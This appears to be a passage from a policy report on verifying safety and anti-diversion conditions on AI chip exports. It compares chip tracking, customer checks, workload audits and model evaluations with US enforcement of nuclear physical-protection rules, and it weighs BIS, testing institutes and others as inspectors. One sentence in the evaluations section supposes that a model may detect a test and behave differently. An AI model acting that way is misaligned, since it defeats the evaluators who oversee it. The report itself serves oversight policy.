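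It was still only under consideration for that bill on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) shows that lawmakers were still interested in such measures on December 3.

Besides signal timing, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted on-site audits, as well as certifications from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. An American cloud company might therefore have been able to certify its own control of its chips, while a foreign operator would have needed an audit or a technical check.

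The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. Together with the H100 demonstration, this suggests that the basic method works. But Google's experience is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a smuggler, because Google has no reason to evade its own tracking.

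### Customer records

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without changing the result of a chip count or a timing check. To find out who is renting, an operator has to check each customer's owners and directors against US lists of restricted parties.

A passed check proves that the operator asked and found no known link, but the customer may still have a hidden parent company. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

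Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough identity checks as moderately effective. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, because a sophisticated buyer could acquire a company that plausibly needs a lot of computing power. An outside auditor could catch an operator that skipped its checks or told sales staff not to ask questions, but might still miss a well-hidden owner.

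Avellar and Grunewald classify these checks as not invasive because they use information that is public or already reported. Operators may disagree when they have to hand over a full customer list, which would be valuable to a competitor.

### Security audits

To check whether a company protects its model weights, an auditor reviews access lists, staff vetting and network limits, and may hire specialists to attempt a break-in. A pass shows that the precautions were in place and withstood any such attempt, but it cannot show that the weights are still secret, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Chip theft is easier to detect because the stolen chip is missing from its rack.

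The auditor also learns how the company's defenses work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring to detect deception. The scale's designers don't consider that level feasible yet. Less demanding audits rely more on the company's honesty.

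### Workload records

An auditor can check reports on computing use against the operator's own records. Avellar and Grunewald describe four steps:

1. The operator gathers bills and logs showing which chips each customer used and for how long.
2. For each job, it multiplies the chips' peak speed by their utilization (the share of that speed they actually reach), the number of seconds and the number of chips.
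3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the total chip-hours billed.
4. It sends the totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 × 10,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 30% utilization, the total would be about 7.7 × 10^24, well below it. An operator that cannot measure utilization has to assume a figure, so the audit may not settle whether a total near the threshold exceeds it.

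A total also does not show whether the customer trained a model or answered millions of users' questions. Software can help distinguish the two uses with data such as power consumption and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

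Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each type. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other jobs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of monitoring as ready for use, since it relies on billing records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and call them novel because export officials do not yet use them. The main extra cost would be preparing and checking the reports. An auditor would learn how much computing each large customer buys and when, but would not need to see the customer's code or data.

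### Model evaluations

None of these methods would expose the untested model in the pathogen example. Only evaluating the model, or learning that no one had evaluated it, would reveal the problem.

An evaluation can show that the developer followed a procedure. The evaluator knows when it received the model, which tests it ran and what the results were. It can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file. Anyone with access to the released file can calculate the code again and check that it is the model the evaluator tested.

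Verifying that the model is safe is much harder. If a test draws out a dangerous ability, the evaluator has strong evidence that the model has it. If the test finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used the wrong prompts or too little computing power. The model may also have detected the test and behaved differently.

Suppose an evaluator sends 300 independent requests for help with a weapon, and the model's safeguards block all of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the safeguards could still fail about 1% of the time, so about 1,000 of every 100,000 such requests could succeed. This estimate assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the evaluator, but determined users would look for questions that work. Developers and users can also change a model after the test by fine-tuning it or giving it new tools.

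A supplier can therefore use a license to enforce a testing procedure, but a license that requires only that the model be safe would not be useful, because the supplier might not discover a breach until someone had been hurt.

Trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a chip, could make evaluations less intrusive. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular test gave a particular result without handing over the weights. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that the environments on AI chips could not yet handle work spread over several chips, which rules out the largest models. The technology would also prove only that the test took place, so the evaluator would still have to choose good tests.

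### Building the checks into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. Signal timing is the simplest. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would place a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it could monitor all instructions and data going in and out.

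The second processor could then sign statements about how much computing a training run used, which data went into it, or whether certain operations took place. An inspector would see the statements but not the model. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and might permanently disable the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because officials could enforce the rules remotely wherever the chip was.

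No chip maker yet sells chips with secure on-chip verification mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. If they started now, they would finish deployment between 2032 and 2034. H100s already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and would not withstand determined tampering.

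Export rules could give chip makers a reason to start building in security features. In October 2023, BIS asked for ideas about exempting chips with features that limit the training of large, dangerous models. In 2024, CNAS proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, contains a more detailed plan. It would let a company in certain countries import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a license if the chips had certified security features. The limit for other chips would fall to 200.

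To be certified, a chip would need to resist tampering. It would also have to let BIS verify its location, become much less useful for prohibited purposes such as training dangerous models, or both. Burga would not use the plan to ease exports to China or Russia, whose governments have the resources to defeat the features. The 1,700-chip allowance came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, so the plan would probably need a new legal basis.

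### Objections to hardware mechanisms

**Security flaws.** A mechanism that can monitor or limit a chip gives attackers a new target. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with serious security flaws and a back door that let officials read private data, but argues that good design can avoid such problems. Its example is Apple's iPhones, where a security module blocks unauthorized software without compromising the user's privacy. This argument is convincing for location checks, which mostly use identity features that chips already have. It is less convincing for a FlexHEG, whose second processor would monitor everything the chip received and sent. FlexHEG's designers recommend building that processor from open-source designs so that outsiders can look for flaws.

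**Remote shutdown.** In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or "kill switches." Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that location checks do not need a kill switch. Under the clause quoted in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill merely does not require kill switches, though the document describes it as forbidding them.

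Buyers also have reason to worry about later laws. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips, and the license would be verified before a chip could connect. The United States could then disable a foreign data center by refusing a license. Gomes's safeguard, which would require several governments to approve any shutdown, would reduce this risk, but nobody has worked out the details.

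Foreign buyers might avoid American chips if they see them as surveillance devices, which Transformer notes could help Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, so buyers who accept the checks would get more chips. That argument works only if BIS relaxes its limits, and the Act's location requirement alone would not make it do so. China's complaint is also weak evidence about other buyers, since China is the main target of the controls.

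### Is diversion really easier to verify?

The table compares the main duties. The ratings for chips, customers and computing use draw on Avellar and Grunewald, and the others are rough judgments.

| Duty | Kind | Method | What does a pass prove? | What is still unproved? | What does the inspector learn? | Verifiability | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips on site | Diversion | Registry, visit and test of a sample | The sampled chips were there that day | Where they go next; who uses them | Layout and equipment | High | High |
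| Keep chips in permitted countries | Diversion | Signal timing | The responding device was close enough | Who uses it; where offline chips are | Rough location | High for connected chips | Low |
| Serve no barred customers | Diversion | Customer records | The operator looked and found no known link | Hidden owners | Names, owners and plans of customers | Medium | Low to medium |
| Protect model weights | Both | Security audit | Precautions were in place | Whether someone has copied the weights | Defenses and staff access | Medium | High |
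| Report computing use | Both | Workload records | Roughly how much each customer used | Exact purpose; work done elsewhere | Size and timing of projects | Medium | Medium |
| Publish a safety framework | Conduct | Reading it | The text exists | Whether the developer follows it | Nothing private | High | None |
| Have a model tested before release | Conduct | Evaluator's report | The tests took place | Whether they missed a danger | The model's abilities, perhaps its weights | High | High |
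| Release only safe models | Conduct | Evaluations | These tests found no danger | Other dangers | The same | Low | High |
| Report all serious incidents | Conduct | Comparing reports with outside evidence | Known incidents match the reports | Incidents nobody else noticed | Failures and weaknesses | Low | Medium |

Whether diversion or a recipient's conduct is easier to verify depends on what is being checked. Counting chips is easier than judging a model's safety, which supports the common claim that diversion is the easier of the two. But checking that a developer has published a safety framework is easier than finding a remote customer's true parent company.

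How easily an outsider can verify a condition depends mostly on the particular duty. Duties are easier to verify if they leave a physical object or public document, and if the recipient has to show that something happened rather than that it did not. An operator can prove that it screened a customer but not that the customer has no secret owner. A developer can produce an incident report but cannot prove that there were no other incidents.

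Verifying conduct conditions tends to be more intrusive than verifying diversion-prevention conditions, even when it is reliable. To check for diversion, an inspector mostly needs information about chips, buildings and customers, whereas many conduct conditions require a closer look at the recipient's own research and products.

The other difference is that in a diversion case, someone knows the answer. The smuggler knows where the chips went and the hidden owner knows who controls the company, so investigators might learn the truth from a document or an informant. With a new model, there may be nobody who knows whether it is safe, including an honest developer that has opened all its files to the inspector. More access can help an inspector catch a developer lying about its tests, but it won't reveal dangers that the tests missed.

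## What happened when nuclear suppliers required physical protection?

Since 1978, the main exporters of nuclear technology have asked buyers to guard it against theft and sabotage, which nuclear law calls physical protection. Auditors have examined several times how well the United States enforced this requirement abroad, so there is a detailed record of how a security condition works after export.

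### The terms of supply

Seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. India had exploded a nuclear device the year before, which showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines, known as INFCIRC/254, are not legally binding. According to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's account of itself, members apply the guidelines through national law and make their own licensing decisions.

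Paragraph 3 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) calls for "effective physical protection levels to prevent unauthorised use and handling." The recipient's government is responsible for providing this protection, but the levels "should be the subject of an agreement between supplier and recipient." Suppliers should also ask which authority is in charge of security and of recovering stolen material.

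An annex sets minimum levels for three categories of material. These are the main ones for material that has not been in a reactor:

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Minimum protection in use and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, plus entry only for vetted people and guards in close contact with response forces |
| II | 500 g to 2 kg | 1 to 5 kg | Constant surveillance and a barrier with few entrances |
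| III | Up to 500 g | Up to 1 kg | Controlled access |

Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235 and can be used in a bomb. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3–5%. Fresh fuel of this kind stays in Category III no matter how much a site holds, while used fuel is normally in Category II.

Physical protection is the nuclear counterpart of a condition to prevent chip diversion. It guards against theft and sabotage, the recipient breaches it by neglecting a precaution, and the duty ends when there is nothing left to guard. Suppliers use separate terms to address the risk that the recipient government will build a bomb itself. The government must promise not to make nuclear explosives and must accept IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors check that nuclear material is still in peaceful use.

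Since 1992, group members have generally supplied a state without nuclear weapons only if it accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including what it bought elsewhere or produced itself. A comparable condition on chip exports would cover every model a developer trains, no matter whose chips it uses. But the group exempted India from the safeguards requirement in 2008, which shows that suppliers may relax even a central condition for an important buyer.

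### The standard behind the terms

The guidelines refer to INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on guarding nuclear material and facilities. The current version is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). A good security system under these recommendations includes vaults, barriers, alarms, careful records of material, and trained guards. The United States led the five-year effort to strengthen them, according to *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012), a fact sheet from NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear security. Another revision is under way, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, wants it to take account of advances in security outside the nuclear industry (NTI (2026)).

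The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection are not legally binding on their own. An Australian government paper, *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, explains that some supply agreements make them binding by naming them as the standard for protecting the material sold.

American law has required physical protection since 1978. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a partner country must guarantee adequate security in its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Adequate security is also a criterion for each export license under the U.S. Code (2023). This requirement covers any bomb-usable material that the recipient produces with the exported goods, such as plutonium made from American fuel in a reactor.

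The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses these exports, requires protection at least comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations in INFCIRC/225. Under its rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Physical security standards* (2025), the NRC judges a country's protection using written assurances from its government and information from visits and other sources. It judges the country as a whole, so a country can pass even if one of its sites has poor security.

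### A safety condition for the most sensitive plants

Enrichment plants increase the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used fuel. Because both can produce bomb material, group members have agreed to export them only to recipients that meet six criteria. Four concern the recipient's record and promises on the spread of nuclear weapons, the fifth concerns physical protection, and the sixth is that the recipient "has committed to IAEA safety standards and adheres to accepted international safety conventions." The July 2011 text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011), already included the sixth criterion.

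A safety commitment is much closer to a true conduct condition than physical protection is, because the harm comes from the recipient. An operator can contaminate its surroundings through carelessness, even if nothing is stolen. It could break its commitment while accounting for every gram of uranium, and the duty makes sense for as long as it runs the plant.

International nuclear safety conventions also resemble some AI proposals in content. One, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation abroad. A duty to report serious AI incidents would serve the same purpose.

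The criterion is still a limited precedent. It applies to enrichment and reprocessing but not to ordinary reactors or fuel. A state can meet it by making a commitment and joining conventions, and the supplier does not have to find that the plant is safe. Enforcement is also vague. If a recipient lapses in safety or physical protection, group members have only a general procedure for consulting one another, though this could end in a cutoff. If the IAEA's board finds that a recipient has broken its safeguards obligations, however, members must hold a special meeting within a month, and they support suspending supplies.

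American licensing rules contain a narrower safety test. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the NRC to find that a reactor export poses no unreasonable risk to public health and safety "in the United States," which leaves out the people abroad who will live near the reactor.

Suppliers of enrichment plants should also seek a binding promise that the recipient will not enrich uranium above 20% in that plant or any other based on the same technology. Such a promise restricts the recipient's own work, as a limit on AI training runs would. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and there is no comparable measurement of how dangerous an AI model is.

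### What did American visitors find?

American teams have visited foreign sites since 1974 to compare their security with the IAEA's recommendations. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counted 55 visits from 1994 through 2010. Sites met the recommendations on 27 visits and fell short on 21, a pass rate of 56%. For the other seven visits, either the team had been unable to assess the site or the records were missing.

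The sites visited were not a random sample. Officials gave priority to countries with the most dangerous material and to places with known problems, which probably lowered the pass rate. But teams needed the host country's permission to visit, and countries may have refused access to some of the worst sites.

Access was a problem because none of the 27 nuclear cooperation agreements then in force gave the United States a right to check a site's security, and most provided only for consultations. The agencies aimed to visit every country with Category I quantities of American material at least once every five years. GAO found that they had met this goal for two countries and estimated that they had missed it for 21 others. It also identified 12 sites that had received Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium and that the agencies had never visited.

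The United States did not know where most of the highly enriched uranium it had exported was. When Congress asked in 1992, the agencies verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg (less than 7%). They did not complete a fuller inventory until 2013. Australia, by contrast, compared its records with those of every partner each year. The gaps in the American records are a good reason to set up a chip registry early.

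A later review, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), reported better results. From April 2009 through March 2015, teams assessed 43 sites, and 32 met the recommendations on the first visit. GAO also lists 13 sites that failed, which would make 45, so the pass rate was between 70% and 74%. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the earlier figure counts visits rather than sites, the two periods overlap, and the IAEA strengthened its recommendations in 2011.

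The 2015 review also found 11 sites that American teams had not visited for at least 20 years. Together they held almost 3,600 kg of American highly enriched uranium. Some countries, including major allies, had resisted access or requests to remove material, although GAO was not sure that the Energy Department had asked to visit all 11 sites. GAO later closed its recommendation about overdue visits because teams had gone to Category I sites "to the extent practicable given access concerns," but seven of the 11 sites were in Category II.

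### What happened to the sites that fell short?

American teams took five years or longer to return after 13 of the 21 failed visits in the 2011 review, though officials said embassy staff and other visitors sometimes checked on improvements.

Persuasion worked in some places, but not everywhere. One country added fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers after an American visit, and GAO staff later saw an armed guard outside the building with the Category I material. At another site, staff described the American visit as a "tour" and had received no written recommendations. In the early 2000s, the supervisor of a research reactor with numerous security problems rejected the American team's findings, saying that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA's recommendations were open to interpretation.

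The United States also paid for improvements or took the material back. By 2011, it had upgraded security at substandard reactors in 10 partner countries and removed more than 1,240 kg of American highly enriched uranium from 24 countries and territories. It expected rich countries to pay for their own upgrades. One country refused help for nine years, until the United States removed all of that country's highly enriched uranium. From 2009 through 2013, American agencies spent about $912 million to remove, dilute and secure vulnerable nuclear material, much of it from outside the United States, and to convert reactors to safer fuel.

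The harshest remedy in the agreements is the United States' right to demand its material back. It can do so if a state without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, but not if the state secures the material poorly. The United States has never used this right.

New purchases gave the United States more leverage. In two cases after 2000, a country applied for American highly enriched uranium and a team then visited the site. Teams also began visiting countries that wanted low-enriched fuel. But fewer research reactors were using highly enriched uranium, so the United States had fewer such sales it could use to gain access to the most dangerous material.

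In 2011, GAO recommended that the State Department seek inspection rights in new agreements. Officials worried about damaging relations with partners. The agreements are also reciprocal, so the United States might have had to open its own sites. As of 2015, the department had not acted because it did not believe partners would accept inspection rights, according to GAO's follow-up notes. Congress had not required them as of September 2016 either.

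It is uncertain whether the condition prevented thefts. The Energy Department pointed out in 2011 that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign site since the 1970s, when two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium disappeared. GAO replied that this was a poor measure because the government's records of the material at those sites were so incomplete. Host countries also had their own reasons to guard the material, so many might have done so without the condition. The clearest benefit was that American teams could cite an agreed standard when they asked for improvements. When that failed, they had to offer money, use a pending sale as leverage or have the material removed.

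### Which features carry over to AI?

Model-weight security is the closest parallel to nuclear physical protection, because both require a recipient to prevent the theft of something dangerous. A supplier could copy much of the nuclear arrangement by agreeing on a security level with the recipient's government, asking which authority will enforce it, and requiring stronger protection for more dangerous models, perhaps using RAND's security levels. The requirement could cover weights trained on exported chips, as the nuclear one covers plutonium made from exported fuel.

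AI models would be much harder to grade by danger than nuclear material. Five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is about as useful to a bomb maker today as it was in 1978, and officials can weigh it. Training compute is a much poorer guide to a model's danger. Someone would have to test a model to put it in the right category, so even a nuclear-style security condition would need evaluations.

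AI standards would also have to change faster than nuclear ones. An NRC official told GAO that partners should protect old exports according to the version of the IAEA's recommendations that the NRC currently uses. A chip license could use the same principle, with security requirements tightening as attackers improve. Recipients would want a say in the changes, since they would be agreeing to rules before they were written.

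Chip suppliers have two advantages over nuclear suppliers. First, AI companies need new chips every few years to keep up, so suppliers have regular opportunities to ask for a visit. Second, mistakes in past sales matter less. Three countries received American nuclear material before 1978 without making today's security commitments, and GAO reported in 2011 that some sites there had unknown security or had gone decades without a visit from an American team. Uranium remains dangerous indefinitely, whereas chips sold without conditions this year will be nearly obsolete in a decade, although the models trained on them could last longer.

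Safety frameworks, evaluations and incident reports have much less in common with physical protection. A government has a strong interest in preventing the theft or sabotage of nuclear material on its own territory. It has less reason to worry about an AI model that may harm only people abroad, especially if testing would delay a domestic company's product. Nuclear suppliers could also refer to security recommendations that many governments already accepted, whereas governments have not agreed on how to test for dangerous AI capabilities or what results a model must achieve.

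The sixth criterion for enrichment and reprocessing plants is a better precedent for these duties. It shows that suppliers can agree to make a recipient's safety commitments a condition of supply, at least for a few very sensitive exports, but it isn't evidence that they can make the recipient keep those commitments. A chip supplier that copied the criterion would ask the recipient's government to commit to AI safety standards but would not check whether the country's developers followed them.

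Any export condition that depends on inspections could run into the same trouble over access. If allies refused to guarantee visits to check fences and guards, they might be even more reluctant to let foreigners examine their companies' unreleased models. But the State Department believed partners would refuse a formal right of access and never tested that belief. BIS's 2024 program for approved data centers required operators to consent in writing to on-site reviews, a stronger commitment than the nuclear agreements contained.

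## Who would check that recipients keep safety conditions?

The supplier state could send officials from its export-control agency or its AI testing body, or it could rely on the recipient state's own regulator, private auditors or a new international agency. Anyone inspecting foreign AI developers would usually need their hosts' permission, as American officials did when they inspected nuclear sites abroad.

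### The export-control agency

BIS decides who gets chips, so companies have a strong reason to answer its questions. It can also get records from US exporters. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation.

To inspect sites abroad, BIS depends on consent or on local police. Its 2024 program required approved data centers to agree in advance to on-site reviews. When BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, Singaporean law enforcement officials went with them, according to a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026).

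The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to check whether recipients keep safety conditions. In testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), BIS head Kessler counts 25 enforcement officials overseas. A 2025 bill to place at least 20 export control officers abroad counted only 11, according to congress.wiki (2025), though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* gives the number of inspections, the law firm Torres Trade Law gives the overall budget, and Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the 2025 enforcement budget.

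| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | – | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | – | 25 | 65 |
| End-use checks | 1,840 in 73 countries | – | – |

Congress may not grant the full request. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked for $303 million for BIS (Axios, 2025) and got $235 million.

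Most end-use checks take place after a shipment arrives. Specialists study shipping and license records and intelligence reports to pick risky shipments, then notify an export control officer, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026). Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. They did just over 1,400 in 2024, according to congress.wiki. These figures cover everything BIS controls, including firearms and aircraft parts.

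BIS could probably inspect the largest AI data centers outside the United States, but not every medium-sized one. This estimate is rough because there is no reliable public count of large AI data centers abroad. Suppose BIS wanted to monitor a third of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If each site held 10,000 chips, there would be about 670 sites, and visiting each twice a year would take nearly three-quarters as many checks as BIS made worldwide in 2025. If each site held 100,000 chips, visiting each twice a year would take only about 7% as many.

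Judging a developer's safety work is a different job. BIS wants 38 more posts in its licensing unit, including some for engineers and technical experts. Kessler said the new staff would support licensing and enforcement, but he did not mention testing AI models. He also said enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and already had more cases than they could handle. The November 2026 rule has since added five countries and remote computing to their work. GAO found that BIS had grown from 403 funded posts in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan.

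Safety inspectors would have fewer companies to check than chip inspectors, since few developers train very large models. When BIS proposed its reporting rule for American developers, it expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. A few dozen people might be enough for similar work abroad, but they would need skills that export officers don't have.

### An agency that also wants the sale

BIS has commercial reasons to overlook a lapse. When it announced the November rule, BIS said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology." BIS also helped negotiate the AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE and lists them among its achievements, so an official who found a serious safety problem at a Gulf developer would cast doubt on the bureau's own deal.

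Some of the people who carry out checks have an even more direct conflict of interest. A GAO review of firearms exports found that BIS used staff from the International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad. BIS had given them too little guidance to be confident that they were qualified and impartial.

BIS also has a financial reason to prefer cases that bring in fines. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, 2026). In fiscal 2025, the enforcement unit brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than twice its budget. If Congress judges the unit by the penalties it collects, its managers have little reason to spend weeks confirming that a developer tested its model properly.

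### Government testing institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main body for testing AI models. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to work with developers through voluntary agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models that developers choose to share. Both employ specialists who can design tests for biological and cyber dangers, but neither was set up with legal power to make a foreign company hand over an unreleased model.

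Evaluators don't need permission to test published weights. CAISI evaluated several of DeepSeek's models in 2025, but it could not order DeepSeek to fix anything.

A chip license could give CAISI the access it lacks by naming it as the evaluator. The dispute over Fable 5 showed how one agency's powers can help another get access, because Anthropic promised the government earlier access for testing while the Commerce Department was restricting the company's models. But CAISI and BIS both belong to that department, so a foreign developer would have reason to ask whether CAISI would share test results with BIS.

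Members of the international network of such institutes compare methods and run joint tests, but the network has no inspectors. Belfield listed ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members in 2024. Of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, only Singapore was on the list. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not on it.

The European Commission's AI Office is the main exception to this lack of power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a foreign developer, evaluate its model and fine it, but only if the developer puts models on the EU market.

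### The recipient's regulator, private auditors and an international agency

The recipient state's regulator could have the strongest legal powers, because national law can let it enter a building, demand records and order a company to withdraw a model, which no foreign inspector can do. Local developers would also be more willing to show it their trade secrets. But few recipient states have many people who can test advanced models, although a regulator could hire outside evaluators.

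The state may own the company that its regulator has to check. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign investment fund, holds a stake in G42, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up the AI company Humain. A regulator that delays a model might cost its own government money and embarrass senior officials. To reduce this risk, a supplier could require the use of an evaluator from outside the country, who would send its conclusion to both governments at the same time.

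Private auditors and evaluators can inspect a developer only if a contract allows it, but an export license can require that contract. The best are as skilled as the government institutes. But if the developer chooses and pays them, they may lose the next job by writing a harsh report. An auditor that expects a client to pay it $1 million a year for ten years risks losing $9 million if it fails the client in the first year. The licensing authority could remove most of this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all developers pay into. BIS already relies on independent laboratories to test H200s bound for China, but those laboratories only measure the chips.

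States outside the American alliance system would find an international agency the easiest to trust, but nobody has created one. Belfield proposes building it in five steps: the national institutes run evaluations, the institutes develop their network, governments agree on safeguards at AI summits, the agency begins monitoring compliance, and the agency tries out data-center inspections. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

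The agency would also have a conflict of interest, because Belfield wants it to promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as monitor safeguards. Its staff might be lenient with a government whose participation they needed.

The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Candidate | Power to enter and demand records | Skill in testing AI | Staff | Main conflict of interest | Recipient's likely trust |
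|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong over US exporters; abroad, needs consent or local police | Low | 25 officials abroad for all controlled goods | Promotes American sales | Low |
| Supplier's testing institute | Only by agreement or license | High | Specialists, but no foreign inspection force | Belongs to the supplier's government | Medium |
| Recipient's regulator | Full, if national law grants it | Usually low at first | Few specialists in most countries | The state may own the company | High |
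| Private auditor | Only by contract | High at the best firms | Can grow with demand | The audited company pays | Medium to high |
| International agency | Whatever a treaty grants | Would have to hire it | None yet | Needs its members' goodwill | High |

### From first report to decision

No supplier state has publicly pursued a chip buyer for breaching an AI safety condition, so the best available comparison is a suspected case of diversion involving Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the site and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

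Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for understating her role at the company, and the government barred her from returning. Investigations of the company and six other people continued. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

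By December 1, 2026, the United States had not publicly charged Megaspeed, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). After about two years of investigation, there was still no public decision on whether any chips had been diverted, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

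The case has also raised doubts about BIS's independence. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this claim from a *New York Times* report that relied mostly on unnamed officials. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported similar allegations about other cases. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book," and nobody has proved the allegations. But foreign governments will probably consider them when deciding whether to accept BIS as a judge of their companies.

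A safety case could move faster if the condition required something easy to check. Suppose the license in the pathogen example had required confirmation from an outside evaluator before release, and the operator, which was also the developer, released its model without that confirmation. The schedule below is illustrative.

| Day | Step | Who could do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher reports that the model helps with pathogens and that no confirmation exists | Anyone |
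| 2 | The developer must produce the confirmation and block the dangerous requests | The recipient's regulator, or another body if the license says so |
| 5 | An official compares the data center's computing records with the notice of the training run | BIS |
| 7–28 | Testers examine the model, including a version that does not refuse requests | A testing institute or private evaluator |
| 35 | The developer responds to the draft findings | The developer |
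| 45 | The safety body decides how serious the breach was | The recipient's regulator or an international agency |
| 50 | The supplier decides what happens to pending shipments | BIS |

The missing confirmation already proves the breach, so most of the schedule is for finding out how dangerous the model was, which should determine the penalty. The public would be safer from the second day if the developer blocked the requests, but only the recipient's regulator could use national law to make it do so. If the developer had already published the weights, the investigation could still lead to a penalty but could not undo the release.

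### What penalties are left once chips are installed?

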